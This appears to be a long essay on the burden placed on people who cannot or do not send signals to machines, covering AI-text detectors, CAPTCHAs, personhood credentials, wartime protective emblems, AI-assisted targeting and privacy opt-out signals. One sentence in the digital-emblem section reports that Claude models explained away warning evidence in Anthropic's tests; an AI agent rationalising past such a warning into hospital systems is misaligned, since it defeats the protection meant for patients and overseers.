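*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of them as AI-generated, and all seven mislabelled the same 18. The detectors were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the test essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%, so the writers' own plain English was more likely to be flagged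 than a version edited by a machine.

Those results come from the detectors of early 2023, and the best ones have improved greatly since. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that on longer passages the commercial detector Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, while an older open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of human text. The samples included news, reviews and novels, so the study is weaker evidence about essays by second-language students.

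Even a small error rate affects many people when a university checks every paper. When Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, it noted that it had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before. At Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 papers, and at 0.1% it would have wrongly flagged 75.

A student accused of using AI has to prove that she didn't, which is hard unless she kept her drafts. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigating. Some students had to hand over notes and their internet search histories to defend themselves. The university has since stopped using Turnitin's detector.

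### CAPTCHAs and disabled users

Websites have asked visitors to prove that they are human for more than twenty years. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters or picking out photographs of buses, meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Blind people can't solve the visual kind, so many sites also offer a recording of characters spoken over background noise. *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (Bursztein et al., 2010) found that three people who heard the same recording all gave the same answer only about 31% of the time. People who are both deaf and blind may be unable to use either version.

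Screen reader users have repeatedly ranked CAPTCHAs as the most troublesome feature of the web in surveys by WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation. hCaptcha, a large provider, has let disabled people skip its picture puzzles if they first register an email address and store a special cookie. They have to identify themselves to get past a test that most visitors can take anonymously.

CAPTCHAs no longer stop capable software. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles et al., 2023) tested 1,400 people on a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and got 50% to 84% right, while bots described in earlier research took less than a second and were almost always right. Many sites now assess a visitor's browser and behaviour in the background instead. This spares most people the puzzle, but it may misjudge someone whose assistive software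 moves around a page in an unusual way.

### The case for personhood credentials

If a website can't recognise people by what they can do, it could ask for proof from someone who has met them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposed digital credentials that let people prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and websites must not be able to link a person's activity across services, even if they work with the issuer. The issuer might be a government or a company, and might check documents or biometrics. The authors, who included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, wanted people to have a choice of issuers.

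Supporters of credentials that prove someone is a person argue that doing without them also causes harm. AI lets one person run thousands of convincing accounts, which can flood a forum, rig reviews or run romance scams on lonely people. Banks pass some of their fraud losses on to all their customers, and honest newcomers face more suspicion and more checks. If websites have no private way to tell people from bots, they may demand passports instead, so a credential could leave people with more privacy than they would likely have without one.

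Limiting each person to one credential would make mass deception more expensive. If people sold their credentials for $20 each, a fraudster who wanted 10,000 accounts would have to pay $200,000 and deal with 10,000 people, whereas email addresses cost almost nothing. The limit would do less against targeted fraud. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. The employee needed to know who was on the call. Proof that a human was on it would not have been enough, because the fraudsters could have had credentials of their own.

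### World's iris enrolment

The best-known attempt to build such a system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Altman co-founded. He therefore has a stake both in a leading maker of AI and in a company that sells a defence against its misuse. World works roughly as follows:

1. A person visits an Orb, a device that photographs her irises and turns them into a code.
2. The system compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled, to check that she is new. It splits the codes between several organisations so that none of them holds a complete one.
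3. Her phone creates a secret, and the system adds a scrambled version of it to a public list.
4. When an app asks for proof, the phone produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that it holds the secret behind some entry on the list without revealing which entry.
5. The phone also sends a number computed from the secret and the app's name. The number stays the same within one app, so she can't register twice, but different apps receive numbers they can't link.

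World reached 10 million enrolled people in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*, and Biometric Update put the figure at over 17 million in early 2026. The later figure is about 0.2% of the world's population, so a website that required World's credential would turn almost everyone away. In October 2026, World launched tools for banks that combine its credentials with checks that a live person is in front of the camera and verification of AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

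Regulators in several countries have stopped or restricted enrolment in World. Indonesia suspended World in May 2025, and Kenya ordered it to delete biometric data, Biometric Update reported. In November, Thailand's data protection authority ruled that collecting iris scans in return for cryptocurrency broke the law and ordered World to delete 1.2 million of them, according to The Record, which also lists bans in Brazil and the Philippines. Colombia also ordered a suspension and deletion that month. World paused enrolment in Thailand without admitting wrongdoing and pointed to the users who rely on it for protection against scams and identity theft, according to Invezz's *Thailand asks Worldcoin to suspend operations and delete all user data* (2025). It has kept expanding elsewhere and opened in Rome in January 2026.

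Many of the objections concern the payment. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator barred World from paying for scans because the money could interfere with free consent, especially among people who need it most. Payment compensates people for the burden of enrolling, but it also makes it harder to tell whether they would have agreed without the money.

### Which costs the privacy designs remove

Similar cryptography could protect photographers. Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that the issuer of an ordinary C2PA certificate can always recognise it. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for each picture, so viewers can't link two pictures to one person, but the issuer still can. Paquin built prototypes of two stronger designs. One uses BBS signatures, which could let a photographer prove that she belongs to a news agency without revealing her name, even to the agency.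 The other adds a zero-knowledge proof to a picture that already has an ordinary signature. The C2PA standard does not yet support BBS signatures, and today's checking tools can't read the zero-knowledge proofs.

| Cost | Do the designs remove it? |
|---|---|
| Viewers or websites link a person's pictures or accounts | Yes, unless the content itself gives her away |
| The issuer traces where she uses her credential | Yes with BBS or zero-knowledge proofs, but not with one-use certificates |
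| She has to buy a device, travel to an Orb or show documents she may lack | No |
| She has to trust the issuer when she enrols | Only partly, since it still scans her eyes or checks her papers |
| Someone forces her to hand over her credential, or pays her for it | No |
| People distrust her if she has no credential | No |

The designs answer the surveillance objection well, provided that companies build them as described and governments don't demand names. But if they make credentials safe enough for most people to use, *s* in the formula will rise, and people who still have none will look more suspicious. A website can limit this harm by giving them a slower route instead of shutting them out, for example by capping how many messages a new account can send in a day. The cap would also restrict a bot that had bought a credential.

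## Civilians and hospitals that must be recognised by military systems

The laws of war contain the oldest body of rules on protective signs, beginning with the red cross, which states adopted in 1864 to mark armies' medical services. A hospital without a red cross on its roof keeps its legal protection, and an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. The default therefore favours people and hospitals that give no signal, but it protects them only if the attacker recognises its own doubt, which is difficult for an AI system and for the people who rely on one.

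### Protection without a sign

The preamble to the *2005 Geneva Protocol III*, which added the red crystal to the older emblems, states that the duty to respect protected people and objects is "not dependent on use of the distinctive emblems". The technical rules on identification, reprinted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1996), likewise "do not in and of themselves establish the right to protection". Chatham House, a British research institute, adds that nobody is obliged to use the emblem. The emblem helps enemy forces carry out a duty they already have.

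Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, has the main rules for people who carry no sign. Under Article 50, if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 has a similar presumption for buildings. The duty to signal falls mainly on fighters:

| Who or what | Duty to signal | Treatment without the signal |
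|---|---|---|
| Civilian | None | Counts as a civilian in case of doubt |
| School, house or place of worship | None | In case of doubt, presumed not to be in military use |
| Hospital | None, though the warring parties should try to make it identifiable | Keeps its protection |
| Medical aircraft over enemy-held land | Needs the enemy's prior agreement | Must try to identify itself; once the enemy recognises it, the enemy must allow time to comply with orders before attacking |
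| Fighter taking part in an attack | Must be distinguishable from civilians | May lose prisoner-of-war status |
| Fighter who wants to surrender | Must clearly express that intention | Remains open to attack unless captured or incapacitated |

Medical aircraft are a partial exception because an unknown aircraft may be a threat and there is little time to find out. Article 18 of the Protocol also says each side must try to adopt methods for recognising marked medical units, so an army can't leave identification entirely to the hospital.

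The presumption can endanger soldiers, since enemy fighters can pose as civilians to get close to them. The Protocol prohibits this as *perfidy* when the aim is to kill, injure or capture. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applied only where substantial doubt remained and did not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but since 2023 it has instructed commanders, in its military's law of war manual, to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

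### Emblems that machines can read

States made the emblem partly machine-readable long before modern AI. The technical rules recommend painting the red part over black primer so that infrared instruments can pick it out. They also provide for a blue light that flashes 60 to 100 times a minute, a radio message giving a medical convoy's position and route, radar transponder codes, and an underwater sound signal that submarines can detect.

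All of these signals also reveal where the hospital or convoy is. Chatham House reports that, after a series of Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and staff, Danish forces in Afghanistan advised medical personnel not to display the emblem. Medical organisations in other recent conflicts have also left vehicles and buildings unmarked for fear of being attacked. They could do this without losing their legal protection, whereas a balloonist who switched off a beacon under the proposed US drone rule would lose priority over drones.

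The emblem also depends on trust that only protected people use it. Chatham House found that states have worked hard to stop pharmacies and other businesses from misusing it, but have paid much less attention to misuse during wars. Most have not made clear which authority should supervise its use in wartime.

### The digital emblem

A red cross on a hospital's roof is no help to someone attacking its computers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been working since 2020 on a *digital emblem*, which would mark the servers and networks of hospitals and humanitarian organisations. ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes its preferred design, the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM). A check would work roughly like this:

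1. The hospital publishes a signed statement that lists its internet addresses and claims protection for them.
2. An authority that others may trust, such as a government or the ICRC, signs an endorsement of the hospital's key.
3. Before a cyber operation, a military unit's software looks for an emblem at the address it has found.
4. The software checks the signatures and whether the unit trusts the endorsing authority.
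5. If the emblem is valid, the unit should leave the system alone. If there is none, the unit still has to find out what the system is.

The designers want military units to be able to check whether a server is marked as protected without revealing that they are looking, because an army would probably not check if doing so exposed its plans. Digital signatures also make it harder for an army to mark its own servers as a hospital's, though a dishonest government could still endorse a false claim.

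The main objection is that an emblem that software can easily find would also help criminals and hostile states list hospitals, which often have weak security and urgent reasons to pay a ransom. The extra risk may be small for a hospital whose name is already in its web address. It is greater for an aid group that keeps sensitive records on an anonymous server, but such a group can leave the emblem off. The emblem does not block an attack, so a hospital that uses it still needs ordinary security.

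A digital emblem could also warn AI agents to stay out of hospitals' systems. However, an agent might explain the warning away, as Claude models did with other evidence during Anthropic's tests.

Standardisation is at an early stage. Ermert reported in *DIEM* that a disagreement over who should be allowed to use the emblem had delayed the start of work at the IETF, the internet standards body. The IETF chartered a working group in May 2025 and told it to produce, "strictly in this order", requirements, an architecture and a protocol that uses the internet's domain name system. The IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* gives November 2025 as the deadline for the last call for comments on the requirements, but the requirements document, Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Digital Emblems* (2026), was still a draft in July.

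The ICRC launched a second phase of the Digital Emblem Project in Geneva that month, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is preparing a technical report, and ITU-T's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* gives January 2028 as the target date. States also have to decide how to add the emblem to the law, which already protects hospitals' computers without it.

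### Sharing coordinates with armies

Aid groups also send armies the coordinates of their buildings and the routes of their convoys, and armies keep *no-strike lists* of places they must not attack. A list can protect a hospital whose flag can't be seen at night, but only if it reaches the people deciding what to attack.

Médecins Sans Frontières had sent US forces the coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, days before an American gunship attacked the hospital on 3 October 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The US military's investigation found that the crew had taken off without the no-strike list. Headquarters had the list, but staff there did not realise that the coordinates the crew reported matched the hospital's.

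In Gaza, Israeli drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen on 1 April 2024, although the charity had agreed their route with the Israeli military. The agreed route had not reached the people carrying out the strike, and Israel's inquiry found that the drone operators could not see the charity's logo on the vehicles' roofs in the dark.

The system failed differently in Syria, where the United Nations passed hospitals' coordinates to Russia and other powers. A 2020 UN inquiry into attacks on sites in the north-west found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out several of them. Some medical workers came to believe that sharing the coordinates was helping the attackers. This is hard to prove because the attackers had other ways to find hospitals. But sharing coordinates offers little protection against an army that intends to attack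 hospitals.

Successes are harder to count because nobody investigates when an army leaves a hospital alone. Coordination clearly helped in Gaza in September 2024, when agreed local pauses in the fighting let health workers vaccinate about 560,000 children against polio. This makes a strong case for sharing locations with an army that wants to avoid mistakes. The danger is that officers come to treat a site's absence from the list as evidence that it is not protected.

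### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that more than 120 children were killed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that a US airstrike on the school was a war crime. As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

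Much of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous sources. According to Bloomberg, an intelligence analyst had noticed years earlier a change at the site, which the US had listed as military but which had become a school. A summary for the Russian state outlet Vesti, *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026), relays the claim that the analyst recorded the change in a tool not connected to the official target database, and that commanders therefore never received it.

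The role of AI is less clear. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting and intelligence system made by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They struck one every 86 seconds on average, though many teams worked at once and planners could have prepared targets in advance. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly blamed old intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

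Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had published none by late November. If the press accounts are right, the presumption in favour of schools failed because nobody with authority over the strike had any doubt. The database entry looked certain, and the information that would have raised doubt was in another system.

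US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reports. This could help, because software can compare a list of thousands of sites with recent information faster than analysts can, but not if the software draws on the same outdated records.

### Whether a machine can recognise doubt

An autonomous weapon goes further than Maven by selecting and attacking targets without further human intervention. To apply Article 50, it must be able to detect when a person's status is in doubt. It can't do this if its classifier has to label everyone either "civilian" or "fighter". A classifier could output a probability instead, but somebody must decide in advance how much doubt rules out an attack, and the probabilities may be unreliable in places unlike those in the training data.

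High accuracy is not enough either. Suppose, for illustration, that software assesses 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. It correctly labels 95% of the fighters but wrongly labels 2% of the civilians as fighters. It would classify about 98% of people correctly, yet it would label 95 fighters and 198 civilians as fighters. About two thirds of the people labelled as fighters would be civilians, so the label alone would leave a great deal of doubt about whether someone was a fighter.

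ICRC (2025) calls for a treaty that would prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons, including those that target people, and restrict others. In 2023, the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General asked states to agree on rules by 2026. They warned this August that the world was "dangerously close" to machines that target humans, according to Al-Monitor (2026). On 21 November, the ICRC renewed its appeal after states failed to start negotiations.

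### Recognising surrender

A fighter gains protection by signalling surrender. Article 41 prohibits attacks on anyone an attacker recognises, or "in the circumstances, should" recognise, as having surrendered, so a poor detector does not automatically excuse an attack. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) argues that surrender is hard for machines to recognise. Raised hands, a white cloth or a dropped rifle can express it, but their meaning depends on the setting and the person's intent. A soldier may raise his hands to climb a wall, or pretend to surrender.

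The philosopher objects to highly autonomous weapons and to those that operate for long periods before they strike. He expects these to remain controversial until they can reliably recognise surrender. He does not conclude that every autonomous weapon is unethical, because one that hits its target soon after launch leaves little time for anyone to surrender, as an ordinary missile does.

One reply is that autonomous weapons should be compared with human soldiers. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, compares how well each can obey the laws of war. Unlike machines, soldiers get frightened, angry and tired. People also make mistakes about surrender. Military logs published by WikiLeaks record that in 2007 a US helicopter crew in Iraq killed two men who had tried to surrender, after a military lawyer advised that nobody could surrender to an aircraft. But in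 1991 Iraqi soldiers had signalled surrender to a US Navy drone by waving white cloths while its operators watched through its camera.

The comparison is fair, but it needs evidence from realistic tests, and armies publish little of it. Image recognition has improved enormously since 2015, which weakens Sparrow's argument about seeing a gesture more than the argument about understanding it. A software fault can also recur in every copy of a weapon, while other soldiers may not share one soldier's misjudgement.

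Armies could agree on an electronic surrender signal, which machines could read much more easily than a gesture. It could save lives if used alongside gestures. But if weapons recognised only the signal, a soldier with a broken transmitter would be unable to surrender, and an army that wanted its troops to keep fighting could withhold transmitters.

### People whose bodies or aids a system may misread

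Someone who can't raise both arms, or doesn't hear an order to stop, may appear to be refusing to surrender. A system might also mistake a crutch or a prosthetic limb for a weapon. Gerard Quinn, then the UN's expert on disability rights, questioned a system's ability to make the "nuanced determination" of whether an assistive device makes someone a threat. He is quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2023), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

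Human Rights Watch argues that developers' biases and choice of training data could make autonomous weapons discriminate against disabled people, and that operators who don't understand how a system makes decisions may be unable to correct it. These are predictions rather than findings from combat, but they are plausible because research on civilian systems has found similar failures, such as vehicles in a simulation that drove into a woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards.

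Warnings can fail disabled people too. An army may tell civilians to leave an area before it attacks, but those who stay are still civilians. Murto (2026), in *Civilian protection has a dependency chain problem*, points out that a disabled person may need an assistant, accessible transport, medication and electricity to act on a warning. Murto, who has spinal muscular atrophy and relies on personal assistants, proposes that armies and aid groups check all of these dependencies instead of assuming that everyone who received a warning is protected. Software that treated everyone left in an evacuated area as a fighter would most endanger the people who could not leave.

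## People who cannot or dare not send the signal

Unlike an unmarked hospital in wartime, people who don't send the signal often lose protection. This extra risk falls more heavily on people who are short of money, time, skill or trust in the authorities, because they are more likely to stay silent, and on people who can never signal.

### Learning, compliance and psychological costs

Similarly, many people never claim government benefits they are legally entitled to. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey's *Administrative Burden* (2014) calls the obstacles *administrative burdens* and divides them into three kinds. *Learning costs* are the effort of finding out that a scheme exists and what it requires, as when an illustrator has to discover that crawlers look for robots.txt. *Compliance costs* are the time, money and paperwork it takes to meet the requirements, such as buying a beacon for a glider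 and keeping it charged. *Psychological costs* include stress, stigma and loss of control, which a woman may feel when she has to send a photo of her face to a search engine she wants nothing to do with.

Lack of information and the difficulty of applying can keep people from getting help they qualify for. For *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo ran an experiment with about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those who heard nothing from the researchers enrolled, compared with 11% of those told that they probably qualified and 18% of those also offered help with the application.

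Evidence is mixed on whether small hurdles mainly deter people who have little need for what is on offer, as economists have sometimes argued in defending them. In Pennsylvania, the people who enrolled because of the information or help were healthier and had higher incomes than those who enrolled without it, which fits the argument. But *Who Is Screened Out?* (Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li, 2019) found that closing local Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits, reduced the number of recipients nearby by 16%, with the largest effects among people who had moderately severe conditions and little education.

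The argument is weaker still for many signals, because people often can't tell how much they need one. A crop duster may know that she often meets drones, but a pedestrian can't know which car will fail to detect him, or when. Bearson and Sunstein (2023), in *Take up*, point out that these three burdens reduce participation even when an offer clearly benefits people. A deployer therefore can't infer that someone who sends no signal doesn't want protection.

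Moynihan, in *Administrative burden as a mechanism*, adds that the effects of burdens accumulate over time. Each deployer sees only its own signal, which may be easy to send, but a person may need to send many. If she has a 90% chance of sending each of ten signals, and the chances are independent, she has only about a 35% chance of sending all ten.

### How far a default moves people

Changing the default can have a large effect even when the options stay the same. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would donate their organs. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate; of those who had to opt out, 82% remained donors; and of those who had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. So under the opt-in rule, many people who would have said yes if asked ended up as non-donors. The choice was hypothetical, but defaults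 also affect real money. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 86% among these employees and 49% among those who had joined the year before and had to sign up.

The main meta-analysis, by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), combined 58 default experiments with more than 70,000 participants in total. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% under opt-in to roughly 77% under opt-out. The effect varied widely, and some experiments found none. The average may also be too high, because journals prefer striking results. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) adjusted for this in a larger collection of experiments on nudges of all kinds, little average effect remained. Particular defaults, such as the one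 in the pension plan, could still have large effects.

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined refusals of AI training on 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites. Some website builders and hosting companies write a refusal into robots.txt unless the owner changes it, and 60% to 95% of their customers' sites carry one. Where owners have to switch the refusal on, at most 2.1% of sites do. The data are observational, and owners who dislike AI may prefer platforms that refuse by default, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

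Companies' default settings accounted for 78% of refusals on the Czech sites. Lawenda calls this *delegated consent*, because the platform makes the choice unless its customer changes it. Under EU law, however, a refusal counts only if the owner of the rights has "expressly reserved" them, so an AI company might argue that a refusal set by a website builder doesn't count. Advertisers used a similar argument against Do Not Track.

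### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Someone who reads a news site is usually a third party to the advertising companies whose code the page loads. These companies can follow her from site to site and build a profile of her. Do Not Track was a browser setting that added a short message to every request, asking the recipients not to track her.

*Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (Zimmeck, 2026) describes how the Do Not Track signal failed. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. An American advertising industry group told its members that they did not have to respect a choice made by a browser's maker. Roy Fielding, an editor of the standard, changed the widely used Apache web server to ignore the signal from that browser, though Apache reversed the change within weeks. In 2013 California passed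 a law that required websites only to disclose how they responded to the signal.

The standards body W3C closed the Do Not Track project with *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), citing too little adoption. The document argues that sending the message by default would "make its presence in a request meaningless". That is a fair point, because a voluntary signal depends on recipients believing that the user chose it. But the same document lets servers interpret a missing signal as they see fit, unless the law requires otherwise. A company could therefore dismiss a refusal because the user might not have chosen it, yet treat a missing signal as permission even though the user might not have chosen that either. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2025) record that Firefox removed the setting in February 2025. The browser now points users to a successor, Global Privacy Control (GPC).

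Global Privacy Control (GPC) is also a signal sent by the browser, but it has legal force in some places. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GPC*, notes that California first created the right to refuse the sale of personal data, and privacy advocates then designed a signal to exercise it. By several counts, twelve US states now require companies to respect such signals. *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* reports a survey in which 94% of participants said they would turn GPC on. Yet *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) found that browsers with a built-in GPC setting had less than 5% of the US market. Survey participants may overstate their interest, but most Americans would have had to install extra software or change browsers to send the signal.

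From 1 January 2027, California will require every browser to offer the setting, though users will still have to find it and switch it on. Colorado forbids browsers that come pre-installed on a device from sending the signal by default, because the law requires an "affirmative, freely given, and unambiguous choice". Zimmeck, who helped create GPC, argues that choosing a browser marketed as private counts as a choice. He accepts that sending the signal by default would be an overreach in a browser that isn't marketed that way.

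Even people who send the signal often get little protection. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular websites from California in late 2025. Websites use standard messages to pass a visitor's choice on to advertisers, but 82.7% of the advertisers in the study never received one. Opting out by any method only slightly reduced the advertising material that pages loaded. In a separate audit, reported in The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*, the firm webXray alleged that Google ignored the signal 86% of the time. Google says in its documentation that it restricts advertising when it receives the signal.

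California has fined companies for ignoring Global Privacy Control (GPC) signals, including $2.75 million for Disney in February 2026. On 4 December its privacy regulator, CalPrivacy (2026), proposed rules that would require businesses to honour such signals before using tracking technology to sell or share data. The law has made GPC more effective than Do Not Track, but enforcement is still catching up.

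AI agents will make it harder to communicate a refusal. A browser can attach a GPC signal to every request, but an agent booking a trip may give the traveller's details to other agents she has never heard of, and each would have to pass on her refusal. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) want agents, by default, to use only the data a task needs, which would also protect people who have expressed no preference.

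### Six reasons for silence

People stay silent for different reasons, and what helps one person may be useless or dangerous for another:

| Reason for silence | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| They do not know about the signal | An artist who has never heard of robots.txt | Information, or a platform that signals for her |
| They cannot afford it | A family without a phone, where the beacon is an app | Subsidies or free devices |
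| They cannot operate it | A man with dementia who forgets to charge his beacon | Simpler devices or a helper |
| It would endanger them | A woman hiding from an abusive former partner | An anonymous signal, if one exists |
| They refuse on principle | Someone who will not let a company scan her eyes | A less intrusive alternative |
| They can never signal | A toddler, a dead singer or a wild deer | A parent or heir for the first two |

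Many people cannot send the signal because of cost or lack of access. The UN's telecommunications agency estimates that 2 billion people, about a quarter of the world's population, are offline (ITU, 2026). Internet use is 93% in high-income countries but 32% in low-income ones, where only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone. Someone who has never been online can still end up in a training set through a relative's photographs.

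Signals that require proof of identity exclude a different but overlapping group. More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, many of them children whose births were never registered, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) notes that women are disproportionately affected. About 2.9 billion people, including many who have paper documents, lack a digital identity they can use for online transactions, according to ESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification*.

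People in danger may understand the signal and have everything they need to send it, but sending it could lead an abuser to a woman in hiding or expose a journalist's source. Undocumented migrants risk a company or agency sharing its records with immigration officers.

This fear can also deter people who are not at risk themselves. *Fear and the Safety Net* (2018), by Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang, studied an American programme that checked the fingerprints of people under arrest against immigration records. As the programme spread, fewer Hispanic citizens signed up for food assistance and health insurance, although it could not deport them. Alsan and Yang think these citizens feared exposing relatives or friends. A promise not to share data may not reassure such families, since a later government could break it.

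People who refuse on principle have a weaker claim to special treatment, because they could signal if they wanted to. But some are defending interests that the law also protects, such as control over biometric data. Agreeing to an eye scan is hardly a free choice if refusing means losing access to most websites.

Somebody else can sometimes signal for those who never can. Parents can put a beacon on a child's school bag, and heirs can object to fake videos of a dead relative, if they know about the system. A dog's owner can buy it a tag, but nobody can tag every wild animal. In 2017 Volvo said kangaroos were confusing its cars' animal detection because their hopping made it hard to judge their distance. The only practical remedy was to improve the detector.

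### How rising uptake can widen a gap

Suppose two groups of equal size meet the same machine equally often. As in the earlier example, it misses 0.1% of people who signal and 5% of those who don't. In group A, 95% of people signal, and in group B, 50% do. Their overall miss rates are:

Group A: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%

Group B: 0.50 × 0.1% + 0.50 × 5% = 2.55%

The machine applies the same rule to both groups but misses people in group B more than seven times as often. If *aA* and *aB* are the shares who signal, the gap between the two miss rates is:

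(aA − aB) × (m0 − m1)

The gap therefore widens whenever a campaign raises uptake by more percentage points in group A than in group B, even though average uptake has risen. The table shows this and two alternatives, with misses per 100,000 encounters in each group:

| | Uptake in A | Uptake in B | Misses in A | Misses in B | Gap | B's risk relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95% | 50% | 345 | 2,550 | 2,205 | 7.4 times |
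| Campaign that mostly reaches A | 99% | 51% | 149 | 2,501 | 2,352 | 16.8 times |
| Campaign that mostly reaches B | 99% | 60% | 149 | 2,060 | 1,911 | 13.8 times |
| Miss rate for silent people halved, no campaign | 95% | 50% | 220 | 1,300 | 1,080 | 5.9 times |

The first campaign is still worth running if it is cheap, since it prevents misses in both groups and makes nobody worse off. The second is better for group B, although B's relative risk still rises from its starting point, so a growing ratio does not always mean that the disadvantaged group is getting worse off. Improving the detector prevents the most misses in group B, because most of the silent people are in that group, but it may cost the deployer far more than a campaign.

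The example assumes the detector works equally well on both groups. If it also performs worse on group B, as some research detectors do on children, the gap will be larger.

### What subsidies, free devices and automatic enrolment can fix

When people are excluded because they don't know about a signal or can't afford it, the fault lies in how deployers and governments introduced the signal, and they can fix it without giving the signal up. They could pay for beacons, help people use them and enrol people automatically. People who lack knowledge or money may be the largest excluded groups for many systems. Simplifying the process also helps. CalPrivacy's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026) describes a state service that lets residents use a single request to ask hundreds of data brokers to delete their information.

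But subsidies only help people who claim them. In 2016 the FAA offered 20,000 rebates of $500 towards ADS-B equipment for small aircraft, and nearly half were still unclaimed when the offer closed a year later. The rebate covered only part of the cost, and the equipment would not become mandatory until 2020. Even a free device has to be charged, updated and carried, which may be too much for someone with dementia.

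Automatic enrolment avoids most of these difficulties, and the evidence on defaults suggests it would reach far more people. Phone makers could, for example, turn every phone into a pedestrian beacon. In high-income countries, where more than 95% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, this would cover most adults. But it would also broadcast the position of the woman in hiding. Changing the phone's identifier frequently would make her harder to follow, and a switch would let her turn the beacon off, but then she would again be sending no signal. Automatic enrolment in a face registry would include people who object to having their faces collected.

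Automatic refusals of AI training avoid this problem because they reveal almost nothing about the author. But if every website sent one, refusals would no longer show which owners had made a choice. A law requiring permission for training would protect the same sites without any signal, and it would also cover authors who have no website.

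## Who should bear the cost under the economics and law of accidents

Protecting people who send no signal costs money. A deployer that has to buy better sensors or ask permission will probably pass some of the expense on to its customers, while one that relies on signals leaves outsiders to pay. In economics, an *externality* is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it, such as factory smoke drifting over the neighbours. The price of a beacon that a glider pilot buys because of delivery drones is also an externality, and so is the injury she may suffer without one. If the drone company pays for neither, it will tend to fly more and spend less on sensors than it would if it paid for both.

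### Coase on harm that runs both ways

When a factory's smoke harmed its neighbours, the usual remedy was to make the factory pay, through damages or a tax. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that this treats one side as the sole cause of "a problem of a reciprocal nature". Stopping the smoke helps the neighbours but harms the factory, so the law has to decide which harm is worse.

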